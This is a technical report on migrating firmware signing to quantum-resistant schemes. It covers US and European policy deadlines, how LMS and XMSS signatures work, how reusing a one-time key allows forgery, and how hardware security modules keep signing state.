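Most commercial manufacturers sign firmware on servers that are not National Security Systems. The NSA expects them to use code that could pass the algorithm tests. It recommends that they sign and keep state in hardware such as an HSM, but does not require CMVP validation for that hardware. Stern (2024), in *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0*, describes this as flexibility to help vendors meet the firmware dates. Manufacturers probably needed it, since CMVP validation takes around 18 months or longer, according to *US Federal PQC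 Mandate After June 2026*.

An agency that signs firmware for a few hundred devices needs a validated module, while a manufacturer whose key controls millions of chips does not, even though reusing a one-time key is equally dangerous for both and the manufacturer's mistake would affect far more equipment. The NSA may have recognized this problem. In April 2024 it wrote that signers outside National Security Systems "are not subject to" CNSA requirements, and by December it had changed this to "may not be subject to". A manufacturer that signs for government equipment should ask whether the requirements apply to it.

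### What the rules mean for a manufacturer or owner

A chip maker with no government customers has no obligation under CNSA 2.0. It can use SLH-DSA or a multi-tree scheme, or keep RSA and accept the risk. But chip makers do not always know who the final buyer will be. If a server company puts the chip into a machine for the Air Force, it will need a compliant root of trust and will ask the chip maker for one. *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* predicts that large contractors will pass these requirements down to component suppliers that never deal with a government agency.

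If the manufacturer of the example chip from the previous section sells into National Security Systems, it has to choose LMS, XMSS or ML-DSA-87 by the 2027 design freeze and get the verification code through the algorithm tests. The chip ships in 2029, so any new product built around it will reach NIAP after the start of 2028, when every cryptographic function has to comply. If the ROM verifies only RSA signatures, the chip will be shut out of this market from launch.

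In March 2026, Stern asked vendors to ensure that all new hardware could at least be upgraded to full quantum resistance, which "likely requires a QR [quantum-resistant] signature for the root of trust". The revised Protection Profiles he described require quantum-resistant updates as a minimum, and only some go further. A product evaluated before 2028 could therefore meet its profile with quantum-resistant updates and a boot check that still relies on an older signature. Someone who could forge that signature and had physical access to the device could still write an image directly to the flash.

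Owners of equipment already in use have to upgrade it too, unless they obtain a waiver. The update to CNSSP 15 cancelled eight years of earlier waivers. The NSA expects owners to finish by 31 December 2030 and warns that some will need new hardware. An owner can install a new signature check if the old one is in updatable code, but has to replace the device if it is in ROM, even if the device was meant to run until 2040.

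Until then, the owner has to keep reporting a system as long as any component is not quantum-resistant, even if the only such component is one chip with an RSA boot check. This reporting is required under National Security Memorandum 10, the 2022 presidential memorandum that set 2035 as the overall goal.

### Whether firmware met the 2025 milestone

No public figures show how many National Security Systems used CNSA 2.0 firmware signatures by the end of 2025. Indirect evidence suggests that manufacturers could buy the tools on time but that few had to use them.

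By December 2024, according to an NSA FAQ, validated LMS and XMSS were commercially available, and the agency expected some long-lived firmware signatures to transition in 2025. OpenTitan already had a hash-based boot check. But in the same FAQ, the NSA ruled out enforcing any transition before 31 December 2025 on systems with current NIAP validation. In 2026, atsec's *What NIAP's Latest CAVP Mapping Means for CNSA Compliance* still described CNSA 2.0 as "not yet mandatory" in evaluations. In a presentation that March, Stern promised new Protection Profiles by the end of the year. A vendor could therefore pass an evaluation in 2025 with RSA-signed firmware.

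The target also became weaker. *Discussing NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0*, by the HSM manufacturer Utimaco, summarises the original 2022 version, under which new software and firmware would use CNSA 2.0 signatures by 2025, and all deployed software and firmware by 2030. In April 2024, the 2025 milestone became a preference that applied where products were available, and in December it disappeared from the FAQ. The government almost certainly missed the milestone as worded in 2022, but the April 2024 version would have been hard to miss because it excused owners who could not find a suitable product.

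Better figures may exist soon. A June 2026 executive order requires the NSA's director to report to the President on the migration of National Security Systems by 19 December 2026 and every year after, but it does not require the director to publish the reports.

### Civilian agencies and other governments

That order is the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, and its migration deadlines apply to civilian systems. Agencies must introduce post-quantum key establishment, in which two computers agree on an encryption key, by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. Both deadlines cover only "high value assets" and "high impact systems", the categories for the government's most sensitive information and services. The order leaves National Security Systems to the NSA.

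The NSA wanted firmware signatures to migrate first, but the civilian timetable puts signatures last. *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* defends the civilian order on the grounds that adversaries can already record encrypted traffic, and that changing signatures means rebuilding whole systems of certificates. This order is reasonable for networks but suits boot ROMs badly. An agency that buys servers in 2027 and plans to keep them until 2034 will have to replace them three years early if they belong to a high-impact system and their boot check accepts only RSA.

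Two days after the order, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) set out the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) five phases for agencies. The fourth phase, in 2031, is signature migration for the priority systems, and the remaining systems have until 2035. None of the phases is specific to firmware. Under the closest provision, agencies are to identify systems that cannot support post-quantum or hybrid cryptography and prioritize them for replacement.

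The technical appendix to the memorandum lists ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures but not LMS or XMSS, so ML-DSA is the only signature scheme it shares with CNSA 2.0. LMS and XMSS are probably still allowed for civilian use, because Vought also tells agencies to align their plans with NIST's transition report, in which Moody and colleagues include both schemes. A manufacturer that wants one signature check that is clearly acceptable in both markets can use ML-DSA-87. It should not rely on the appendix for sizes, because the appendix puts ML-DSA signatures at about 1 to 2 kilobytes, while an ML-DSA-87 signature takes about 4.6 kilobytes.

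NIST's final report, from October 2026, is more lenient than the NSA about equipment in use. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030. An agency can still use a deprecated algorithm if it accepts the risk, until the ban takes effect after 2035. A low-priority civilian device with an RSA boot check could therefore stay in service five years longer than the same device in a National Security System.

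Government contractors may face an earlier deadline. Under the executive order, procurement regulators must propose a rule by 19 December 2026 that would require covered contractors to comply with NIST's post-quantum standards by the end of 2030. *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* describes a separate strategy for the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), under which all of the department's systems must support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 and use it by the end of 2031. A product that protects only confidentiality does not meet the requirement.

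European governments have chosen similar years. In March 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to have a plan by 2028, complete the most important migrations by 2031 and finish by 2035. The European Union's June 2025 roadmap aims to migrate high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and medium-risk ones by the end of 2035. It also aims to have quantum-safe firmware upgrades enabled by default by the end of 2030. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and its counterparts in 17 other member states had already asked for the most sensitive uses to be protected by the end of 2030, but they were concerned with recorded traffic, not boot checks. None of these recommendations stops a manufacturer from selling a chip that checks only RSA signatures.

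## How LMS and XMSS sign, and what key reuse allows

For firmware, the NSA recommends LMS with SHA-256/192 and accepts XMSS. Both follow a design from 1979 in which the signer has thousands of small one-time keys, joined by a tree of hashes under one short verification key. *Leighton-Micali Hash-Based Signatures* (McGrew, Curcio and Fluhrer, 2019), known as RFC 8554, specifies LMS. *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020), known as SP 800-208, lists the versions of both schemes that NIST approves.

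With this design, a signer who uses a one-time key twice reveals enough information for someone with an ordinary computer to forge firmware signatures.

### Signing a digit with a hash chain

A small example with decimal digits shows how a one-time key works. The signer picks a random secret $x$ and hashes it nine times, which gives a chain of ten values: $x, H(x), H^2(x), \ldots, H^9(x)$. The signer publishes the last value and keeps the others secret. To sign a digit $a$, the signer reveals $H^a(x)$. The verifier hashes it another $9-a$ times and checks that the result matches the published value. Nobody else could have produced the revealed value, because going back along the chain means finding an input to $H$ from its output.

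Going forward is easy, however. Anyone who sees the signature on a 2 can hash it three more times and get a valid signature on a 5. The Winternitz scheme, which LMS and XMSS both use, prevents this with a checksum. For each digit, the signer counts the steps left to the end of the chain, then adds up the counts and signs the total with extra chains. For digits $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ in base $b$, the checksum is

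$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} (b-1-a_i).$$

Suppose the message is 27. Its digits have 7 and 2 steps left, so the checksum is 9, written as 09. The signer uses four chains, one for each of the digits 2, 7, 0 and 9. A forger who moves the 7 forward to an 8 changes the checksum to 08, and would have to move the last chain back from 9 to 8. Every other forgery fails in the same way, because raising a message digit lowers the checksum, and a lower number always has at least one lower digit.

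A real signer first hashes the firmware, then signs the digits of the hash, or digest. Cooper and colleagues give an example with a 32-bit digest, which is eight hexadecimal digits, 63F1E90B. Its checksum is 61, or 3D in hexadecimal, which adds two digits, so the signature needs ten chains of 16 values each.

### Joining one-time keys in a tree

A manufacturer needs more than one signature, but a chip has no room for thousands of one-time verification keys. A Merkle tree reduces them to one hash. The signer hashes each one-time verification key to make a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. The chip stores only the root and a few bytes that identify the key.

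In a tree with eight leaves, numbered 0 to 7, the signer adds three hashes to a signature from one-time key 2: leaf 3, the node above leaves 0 and 1, and the node above leaves 4 to 7. The verifier computes leaf 2 from the signature, hashes it with leaf 3, hashes the result with the node above leaves 0 and 1, and hashes that result with the node above leaves 4 to 7. If the final hash matches the stored root, key 2 belongs to the tree. To pass off their own one-time key as part of the tree, a forger would have to find a second input that produces one of the hashes already in it.

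A tree of height 15 holds $2^{15}$, or 32,768, one-time keys, and each signature includes 15 hashes that connect its key to the root. Doubling the number of keys adds only one hash to the signature.

### LMS at the recommended hash length

LMS has three settings: the hash function, the height $h$ of the tree and the Winternitz parameter $w$, which is the number of bits in each digit. A common choice with SHA-256/192 is $w=4$ and $h=15$. The digest has 192 bits, or 48 hexadecimal digits. The largest possible checksum is $48 \times 15 = 720$, which takes three hexadecimal digits, so a one-time key has $48 + 3 = 51$ chains. Cooper and colleagues list the same number.

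The signature is mostly chain values:

| Part of the signature | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Number of the leaf used | 4 |
| Two codes that identify the parameters | 8 |
| Random value hashed with the firmware | 24 |
| 51 chain values of 24 bytes | 1,224 |
| 15 tree hashes of 24 bytes | 360 |
| Total | 1,620 |

*Additional Parameter Sets for HSS/LMS Hash-Based Signatures* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2025) gives 1,624 bytes for the same settings because it includes a four-byte header from the multi-tree format. The verification key takes 48 bytes: two four-byte codes, a 16-byte identifier for the tree and the 24-byte root. The SHA-384 hash in Caliptra's fuses is the same length, so storing a SHA-384 hash of an LMS key instead of the key itself saves no fuses.

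To check a signature, the boot ROM takes these steps:

1. It reads the leaf number and confirms that the parameter codes match those in the verification key and that the signature has the right length.
2. It hashes the tree's identifier, the leaf number, the random value and the firmware together, splits the digest into 48 digits and computes the three checksum digits.
3. For each of the 51 chains, it takes the value in the signature and hashes it as many more times as the digit requires to reach the end of the chain.
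4. It hashes the 51 ends together, which gives the one-time verification key, and hashes that key to get the leaf.
5. It combines the leaf with the 15 tree hashes in turn, using the leaf number to decide which value goes on the left at each level.
6. It compares the result with the root in the verification key and rejects the firmware if they differ.

On average the ROM takes about half of the $51 \times 15 = 765$ possible chain steps, so it computes roughly 400 short hashes. Much of the code is therefore the hash function. Banegas, Zandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices*, found that the SHA-256 code in RIOT, an operating system for small devices, takes 1,008 bytes on an Arm Cortex-M4 processor. A ROM that already hashes firmware has such a function. The paper's example firmware image is about 52 kilobytes,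 so an LMS signature of this size would add about 3%.

In step 2, the signer picks a new random value for each signature. Outsiders don't know this value in advance, so they cannot prepare a collision, meaning two files with the same hash. The signer could, but with a 192-bit hash it would take about $2^{96}$ tries. Every hash in the scheme also has a different prefix. One tree contains about 25 million chain steps, and without the prefixes an attacker could test each guess against every chain value the signer had published.

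Shortening the hash from 256 to 192 bits reduces the signature at these settings by about 1,050 bytes. Fluhrer and Dang put the remaining strength at 191 bits against ordinary computers. An attacker using Grover's algorithm would need $2^{64}$ quantum computers to finish in the time it takes to compute $2^{64}$ hashes, which is more than 50 years at ten billion hashes a second. A 192-bit hash is therefore a reasonable way to save space even in a chip that will run for decades.

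### Choosing the digit size and the height

A larger $w$ means fewer but longer chains, which makes the signature smaller and the check slower. With SHA-256/192 and a tree of height 15, the formulas of McGrew and colleagues give:

| Bits per digit ($w$) | Chains | Steps in all chains | Signature, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 5,196 |
| 2 | 101 | 303 | 2,820 |
| 4 | 51 | 765 | 1,620 |
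| 8 | 26 | 6,630 | 1,020 |

Raising the Winternitz parameter from four bits to eight shortens the signature by 600 bytes but multiplies the hashing by almost nine. Eight bits suits a device that receives updates over a slow radio link and rarely checks signatures. A boot ROM checks a signature at every start and reads it from local flash, so four bits is usually the better choice.

Each extra level of the tree adds only 24 bytes to the signature and one hash to the chip's check, but it doubles the number of one-time keys the signer has to generate. At height 15 and $w=4$, key generation takes about 25 million hashes. On a 3.3 GHz server processor, with 256-bit hashes and $w=8$, McGrew and colleagues measured key generation times of 6 seconds at height 15, 3 minutes at height 20 and an hour and a half at height 25. They estimate that $w=4$ would be perhaps eight times faster. An HSM may be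 much slower than a server, but it generates the key only once.

The manufacturer has to choose the tree's height before fusing the root, and cannot add one-time keys afterwards. A weekly release for 20 years takes 1,040 signatures, slightly more than the 1,024 in a tree of height 10. Height 15 allows more than four signatures a day over the same period, but a build system that signs every nightly test image with the production key could use them up. Height 20 gives just over a million signatures and makes each one 120 bytes longer than at height 15. If a tree runs out, the manufacturer cannot sign updates for chips in the field, so a designer who is unsure should choose the taller tree.

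A multi-tree scheme also provides more signatures, and it speeds up key generation because the signer can build the lower trees later. But each firmware signature must include a signature from every level. With a tree of height 15 above trees of height 10, a firmware signature takes 3,172 bytes at $w=4$, compared with 1,860 for a single tree of height 25 that can sign as many messages.

### How XMSS differs

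XMSS has the same chains, checksum and tree as LMS. Its main addition is the bitmask, a string of pseudorandom bits that it combines with the input before each hash. XMSS computes the bitmask from a public seed and the position of the hash in the scheme. LMS only adds a prefix to the input.

The masks allow a proof with weaker assumptions. Hülsing (2013), in *W-OTS+*, proved XMSS's one-time scheme secure in the standard model, meaning the proof assumes only specific properties of the hash function. The proof is tight, so designers can calculate the security of given parameters from it without adding a large safety margin. The proofs for LMS use the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a perfectly random table. In one of them, an attacker who can compute $2^{120}$ hashes has a chance below $2^{-129}$ of forging a signature under any of $2^{64}$ LMS keys. The difference between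 the proofs is smaller in practice, because XMSS generates its masks with a hash function and must assume that they look random. No known attack on either scheme is faster than searching for hash inputs.

XMSS pays for its masks in speed. Each step of a chain takes four runs of SHA-256's inner function, where LMS needs one, and McGrew and colleagues accordingly estimate that LMS is about four times faster. They designed neither scheme from scratch, but they did write the LMS specification, so an outside measurement is useful. Romansky, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2025), in *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS*, timed signature checks on one x86 computer, averaging 1,000 runs for each setting:

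| Scheme | Hash length, bits | Signature, kilobytes | Millions of cycles per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS, height 15, $w=4$ | 256 | 2.61 | 0.73 |
| LMS, height 15, $w=8$ | 256 | 1.58 | 5.78 |
| XMSS, height 16 | 256 | 2.63 | 4.28 |
| XMSS, height 16 | 192 | 1.60 | 3.03 |
| ECDSA with P-256 | 256 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

At the same hash length and digit size, XMSS took almost six times as many cycles as LMS to check a signature. Some of the gap probably comes from the code and not the schemes. Romansky and colleagues did not time LMS with 192-bit hashes, but using 51 chains instead of 67 would cut LMS's 0.73 million cycles to about 0.55 million. A 100 MHz chip that needed as many cycles as their computer would check the 256-bit LMS signature in 7 milliseconds and the XMSS one in 43. Small processors usually need more cycles for the same work, so the delays could be several times longer, but a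 hardware SHA-256 unit would shorten them.

XMSS signatures are a few bytes shorter than LMS signatures of the same strength and height. The approved versions of XMSS allow only four-bit digits (written $w=16$ in the XMSS specification, for the 16 possible values) and heights of 10, 16 and 20. An XMSS verification key with 192-bit hashes takes 52 bytes. For a boot ROM, the speed of LMS matters more than the shorter signatures or stronger proof of XMSS, which is consistent with the NSA's preference for LMS.

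### Forging from two signatures

The checksum protects a chain only while the signer has revealed a single value on it. If the signer signs two different digests with the same one-time key, anyone who sees both signatures can take the earlier revealed value on each chain and hash forward from it. The attacker can then sign any digest whose digits and checksum digits all correspond to positions at or beyond these earlier values.

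In the decimal example, suppose the same key signs 27 and 81. Both have the checksum 09.

| | First digit | Second digit | Checksum digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on 27 | 2 | 7 | 0, 9 |
| Signature on 81 | 8 | 1 | 0, 9 |
| Earlier value on each chain | 2 | 1 | 0, 9 |
| Forgery on 54 | 5 | 4 | 0, 9 |

To forge a signature on 54, the attacker takes the first signature's value for the digit 2 and hashes it three more times to get the value for 5. The attacker then hashes the second signature's value for the digit 1 three more times to get the value for 4, and copies the checksum values. The resulting signature is valid. The attacker can also forge signatures on 36, 45, 63 and 72, for a total of five of the 98 messages the signer never signed.

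Other pairs are much worse. If the key signs 27 and 43, the checksums are 09 and 11, and the earlier values are 2, 3, 0 and 1. The checksum hardly limits the attacker, who can sign 49 new messages. These pairs are worse because the leading digits of their checksums differ. The larger checksum often has a small second digit, which the attacker combines with the small leading digit of the other checksum.

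With real parameters, the attacker cannot choose a digest directly, so they prepare malicious firmware, hash it and check whether all 51 digits are high enough. If not, they change the random value and try again. Changing unused bytes at the end of the image instead is faster, because SHA-256 processes its input in order and the attacker can reuse the hash computation for everything before those bytes. The search needs no further contact with the signer and no quantum computer.

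### How long the search takes

A simple estimate treats all 51 digits as independent. A random hexadecimal digit fails only if it is lower than both of the signed digits at its position, so it passes with probability

$$1 - \frac{1}{16^3}\sum_{j=0}^{15} j^2 = 1 - \frac{1240}{4096} \approx 0.697.$$

All 51 digits pass with probability $0.697^{51}$, or about one in 97 million. Groot Bruinderink and Hülsing's 2016 formula gives the same result for these parameters, $2^{26.5}$ tries, which an ordinary laptop could do in minutes.

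The checksum makes the attack harder than this. Fluhrer (2023), in *Oops, I did it again revisited; another look at reusing one-time signatures*, points out that the checksum digits depend on the message digits, and shows that treating them as independent leads to absurd results. At these parameters, it would imply that an attacker could forge from a single signature after about $2^{46.5}$ tries, but the checksum prevents this unless the attacker can break the hash function.

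The checksum depends on the message digits, which makes forgery harder. A typical 48-digit digest has a checksum of about 360, or 168 in hexadecimal. A digest that passes on all its message digits has unusually high digits, so its checksum averages only about 244, or 0F4. The leading digit of that checksum is 0, while both real signatures have almost certainly revealed a 1. The attacker therefore needs a rare digest whose digits meet the lower limit on every chain but still have a low enough total. By a rough calculation, finding one takes around $2^{47}$ tries for a typical pair of signatures, though the number varies greatly between pairs. A good graphics card, at ten billion hashes a second, can make that many tries in about four hours.

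Fluhrer measured the spread by running a program on many random pairs of digests for each set of parameters. For each pair, the program counts the $k$ digests an attacker could sign and divides the number of possible digests by $k$ to get the expected number of tries.

| Hash length and digit size | Tries by the 2016 formula | Fluhrer's result |
|---|---|---|
| 192 bits, $w=4$ | $2^{26.5}$ | More work for almost every pair |
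| 192 bits, $w=8$ | $2^{15.1}$ | More work for about 99.3% of pairs |
| 256 bits, $w=4$ | $2^{34.9}$ | More work on average, but only 1.4% of pairs need $2^{80}$ or more |
| 256 bits, $w=8$ | $2^{19.8}$ | More work for about 99.8% of pairs, but at most $2^{40}$ for about a fifth |

The row for 256 bits and $w=4$ has two separate peaks because forging is much easier when the two signatures have different leading checksum digits, which is also why the two decimal examples came out so differently. The leading digit is 1 for about 80% of digests and 2 for nearly all the rest, so the two signatures differ in that digit about 32% of the time.

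So the 2016 formula was usually too pessimistic, but the practical conclusion drawn from it was right. A manufacturer can't know in advance which pair of digests an accident will produce, and even the strongest of these settings leaves less than 80 bits of security in nearly every case. The 192-bit version of LMS offers 191 bits when the signer uses each key once. The table also shows that eight-bit digits make accidental reuse much easier to exploit, which is another reason to avoid them in firmware signing.

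### What the forger can sign

The attacker can sign any firmware they like by changing the random value until the digest fits. But even an attacker who can submit files for signing cannot choose a pair of digests that makes this search easy, because the signer picks the random value for the genuine signatures.

Reusing a one-time key reveals some later values on 51 chains, but nothing about the seed from which the signer derives the tree's other keys. Each new malicious image takes a new search, but one image is usually enough. A chip accepts a signature from any leaf in the tree, in any order, and keeps no record of which leaves it has already checked. Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues (2026), in *Hash-Based Signatures*, note that the verifier has to trust the signer not to have reused the state. If a million chips have the same root in their fuses, the forged image passes the signature check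 on all of them.

An attacker needs both signatures made with the same leaf to exploit the reuse. If the manufacturer destroys one before it leaves the building, the other is as safe as any normal signature. If it publishes both, anyone can see the mistake by comparing the leaf numbers, which each signature includes in plain form. The manufacturer could then tell chips to refuse that leaf, if the designers had built in a way to do so. Cooper and colleagues consider a procedure for withdrawing compromised keys especially important for these schemes, but they expect it to be hardest to provide in the long-lived devices that most need the schemes.

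Signing the same file twice with the same leaf can also be dangerous, as when an LMS signer crashes and retries a job. The LMS signer picks a new random value each time, so the same firmware gives two unrelated digests, which help an attacker as much as digests of two different files would. XMSS computes the random value from a secret and the leaf number, so signing the same file again with the same leaf produces the same signature and is harmless.

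Reuse in the upper part of a multi-tree scheme does more damage. The one-time keys there sign the roots of lower trees, so an attacker who can forge one of those signatures can attach a lower tree of their own. In an efficient method described by Fluhrer, the attacker generates the left half of a lower tree and fills in the right half with an arbitrary value, which they change until the root has suitable digits. Each try takes about one hash instead of the work of building a new tree. After one successful search, the attacker can use every one-time key in the left half, which is enough to sign 512 firmware images if the lower tree has height 10.

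### Faults that cause reuse

An attacker can also cause key reuse with a fault attack, which disturbs the signing device while it is computing, for example by briefly changing its supply voltage, so that it makes an error. In some multi-tree implementations, the signer uses a one-time key from the upper tree to sign the root of the current lower tree again for every firmware signature. This is normally safe because the root and the signature are the same each time. But if a fault corrupts the root, the signer uses the same one-time key on a different value, and the attacker gets the two signatures they need.

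Cooper and colleagues therefore require the signer to sign each root only once and store the result. This attack does not apply to a single LMS tree, which has no lower roots, and this supports the NSA's decision to exclude multi-tree schemes. A fault that kept the counter from advancing would still cause key reuse. SLH-DSA, the stateless hash-based scheme, contains the same kind of one-time keys, and Fluhrer notes that it would sign two different values with one of them only after a fault.

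These attacks require physical access to the machine that signs, usually an HSM in a guarded room. A chip in a customer's hands never signs, so disturbing it cannot cause key reuse.

### Comparison with a repeated ECDSA nonce

Manufacturers that sign with elliptic curves already have to follow a similar rule. ECDSA, the usual elliptic-curve scheme, needs a fresh secret number, called a nonce, for every signature. With signing key $d$, nonce $k$ and firmware hash $h$, the signer publishes a number $r$ that depends only on $k$, together with

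$$s = \frac{h + rd}{k},$$

where all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. If the signer uses the same $k$ for two hashes $h_1$ and $h_2$, the two signatures have the same $r$, and anyone can compute

$$k = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{s_1 - s_2}, \qquad d = \frac{s_1 k - h_1}{r}.$$

This takes a computer well under a second and gives the attacker the entire signing key. Sony made this mistake when it signed PlayStation 3 software, and in December 2010 a group of hackers showed how to recover the key.

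A single mistake is therefore worse in ECDSA, because the attacker can then sign anything without searching. With LMS, the attacker needs hours of computing for each image and never gets the private key. The difference hardly matters to an attacker who wants to put one malicious image on many chips.

The mistake is easier to prevent in ECDSA, though. The signer can compute the nonce from the signing key and the firmware hash, so that different files get different nonces. It then needs no record of past signatures, and its operators can copy the key to a second HSM or restore it from a backup without risking nonce reuse. An LMS or XMSS signer cannot determine from the firmware which one-time keys are unused, so it must keep a record of them that is never lost, copied or rolled back while the key is in service.

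## Managing state in hardware security modules

An LMS private key consists of a secret seed and a state. The HSM derives every one-time key from the seed, which never changes, so a careful manufacturer would want several copies of it. The state, usually a counter that holds the number of the next unused leaf, changes with every signature, and restoring an old copy can make the HSM reuse one-time keys. Backup routines that have protected RSA and elliptic-curve keys for decades can therefore be unsafe for LMS or XMSS.

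### How careful operators reuse one-time keys

If an operator backs up an HSM when its counter is at 500, and the HSM signs another 120 releases before failing, a new HSM restored from that backup will start again at leaf 500. Restoring the backup is good practice for an RSA key, but with a stateful hash-based key, each of the next 120 releases reuses a leaf from an earlier one. An attacker who kept the earlier releases then has 120 pairs of signatures and can start with the pair that makes forgery easiest.

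Cloning a virtual machine also leads to leaf reuse, because the clone has the same seed and counter as the original, so both sign with the same leaf next. In RFC 10033, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) guidance on state and backups published in September 2026, Wiggers and colleagues warn that live cloning and saving a machine to disk can both cause this, and that it may become more common as companies move work to cloud providers. A signing program that splits into two processes can also reuse a leaf within a single machine.

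Many companies load one RSA key into two HSMs so that signing continues if one fails. If they do this with a new LMS key, both HSMs start at leaf 0, and the first release each one signs uses the same one-time key. The HSMs can synchronize their counters over a network, but only while the connection works.

A power failure can cause a one-time key to be reused even if there is only one copy of the signing key. A program may sign the firmware, send out the signature and then write the new counter to a file. As Cooper and colleagues point out, many operating systems hold such writes in temporary memory and complete them later. If the power fails before the write is complete, the program restarts with the old counter.

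### Saving the counter before releasing the signature

SP 800-208, the NIST standard for LMS and XMSS, requires an HSM that has accepted a signing request to increase the leaf number and store the new value in nonvolatile memory before it releases the signature or accepts another request. If the HSM released the signature first, a crash before the save could let someone forge firmware. In the required order, a crash after the save only wastes one key out of perhaps 32,768, which is harmless.

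Wiggers and colleagues add that saving the state must be irrevocable, and that signing and saving should look like one indivisible operation from outside. Some HSMs have a monotonic counter, which goes up each time software reads it and cannot go down. Such a counter is hard to build in software alone, because whoever controls the disk can restore an old file. NIST therefore validates LMS and XMSS signers only as tamper-resistant hardware.

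Saving the updated state before releasing a signature solves the problem of power loss in one HSM, but a restored backup or a second HSM involves another copy of the key. SP 800-208 forbids such copies, so a conforming HSM must not export the private key, even in encrypted form.

### A 20-year key in a 10-year machine

Wiggers and colleagues expect some keys, such as those for cars and satellites, to last 10 to 20 years or more, while the HSMs that hold them are built to last 5 to 10. The example chip from the earlier sections ships in 2029. An HSM that the manufacturer buys that year reaches the end of its expected life between 2034 and 2039, but customers keep the first chips until 2040 and the last ones until 2043. Under the export ban, the manufacturer cannot move the key to a newer HSM and loses it when the old one fails.

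If the manufacturer lost the signing key, its chips would keep booting the last firmware it signed, but it could never fix a flaw in that firmware. Attackers could exploit any bug found before the chips were scrapped. Losing the key is therefore as serious as reusing part of it, which lets attackers install their own firmware. Loss is probably also more likely, since every HSM eventually fails, while reuse requires a mistake.

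Mattsson (2023) argued in *Preferred hash-based signature algorithm* that the ban makes LMS and XMSS impossible to use in many cases, "especially for firmware update". When the IETF's area directors voted on the draft by Wiggers and colleagues in February 2026, area director Deb Cooley called stateful schemes useless without a secure way to back up or move a key, and described SP 800-208 as "woefully lacking" in this respect.

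Cooper and colleagues anticipated that an HSM might fail. Their main alternative to copying the private key is to spread a multi-tree key over several HSMs. In their example, an organisation needs at most 10,000 signatures. One HSM creates a top tree with 1,024 one-time keys and ten lower trees with 1,024 keys each. A second HSM creates ten more lower trees of the same size. The first HSM then uses the top tree's keys to sign the roots of all 20 lower trees. Either HSM can now produce 10,240 firmware signatures without the other, and no private key has left the HSM that created it.

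NIST does not allow a manufacturer to copy a stateful hash-based signing key, and its main substitute for copying is a multi-tree scheme. CNSA 2.0 does not allow multi-tree schemes, so a manufacturer that follows both sets of rules can use neither option.

### Whether NIST has lifted the ban

NIST has been promising to change the rule for two years. In *Update on SP 800-208*, Moody (2024) announced that the agency would revise the standard to allow key export while limiting the risks. His colleague John Kelsey outlined the plan that November in *Stateful HBS Backups* (2024). NIST's project page, *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures HBS*, still described the revision as in progress in April 2025.

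In December 2025, a developer asked about NIST's plans in *Status of XMSS Test Vectors and support for BC/DR* (business continuity and disaster recovery) (Wheeler, 2025). Hamilton Silberg of NIST replied that the agency wanted to let operators move parts of a tree safely between HSMs without needing a multi-tree scheme. NIST aimed to publish a white paper early in 2026 and then turn it into a revision. *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (ICMC, 2026), the summary of an April talk at a conference on cryptographic modules, says that the restrictions had made these signatures "much less practical to use" and that the speakers would present a timetable.

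No revised standard or public draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In September, Wiggers and colleagues still treated the ban as in force. A manufacturer creating keys now should plan on the 2020 rules, though the change Silberg described would suit firmware well.

### The designs in RFC 10033

Wiggers and colleagues compare ways to keep a signing key available without reusing any of its one-time keys, but they do not recommend one for everybody. The last column of the table below shows whether CNSA 2.0 allows the kind of signature the chip would have to verify.

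| Design | Protects against | Typical failure | Allowed by SP 800-208 | Signature allowed by CNSA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several verification keys | Loss, exhaustion | The HSMs all grow old together | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-tree key over several HSMs | Loss | The top HSM fails before signing enough lower trees | Yes | No |
| Sectors of one tree | Loss, overlap between HSMs | Two HSMs load the same sector | No | Yes |
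| Key transfer | Ageing hardware | The old HSM fails first, or keeps its copy | No | Yes |
| Leaves tied to version numbers | Reuse after a rollback | Someone signs one version twice | Only as a check | Yes |
| Leaves tied to time windows | Reuse after a restore | A clock runs backwards | No, if recovery needs a copy | Yes |
| Reserved intervals | Reuse after power loss | Two HSMs reserve the same leaves | Arguable, and in one HSM only | Yes |
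| Exported sub-tree seeds | Loss of every HSM | Someone restores a seed twice | No | No, except as sectors |

Even where the last column has a "yes", the signer may have other requirements to meet. An agency that needs a validated HSM must also comply with SP 800-208. The NSA expects only that a commercial manufacturer's code be able to pass the algorithm tests, but it isn't clear whether code for a design outside SP 800-208 would pass. A manufacturer should ask the NSA before fusing a root that depends on the answer.

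### Several keys on separate HSMs

A manufacturer can create several LMS keys, each in its own HSM, and build chips that accept any of them. It signs with one key and keeps the others in storage. This is the only design that clearly satisfies both sets of rules and survives the loss of an HSM. An LMS verification key takes only 48 bytes, but some chips have no room for spare keys.

Spares help most against random failures. If each HSM independently had a one-in-five chance of failing before the last update, the chance of losing every key would be 4% with two HSMs and less than 1% with three. Aging is harder to guard against. The manufacturer has to create all the keys before fusing them into devices, so the spare HSMs are as old as the main one, and the same worn part may fail in all of them. Devices with updatable key storage avoid this problem because the current key can sign its successor,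 which a newer HSM can hold. Wiggers and colleagues note that many constrained devices store the key in ROM or fuses and cannot replace it.

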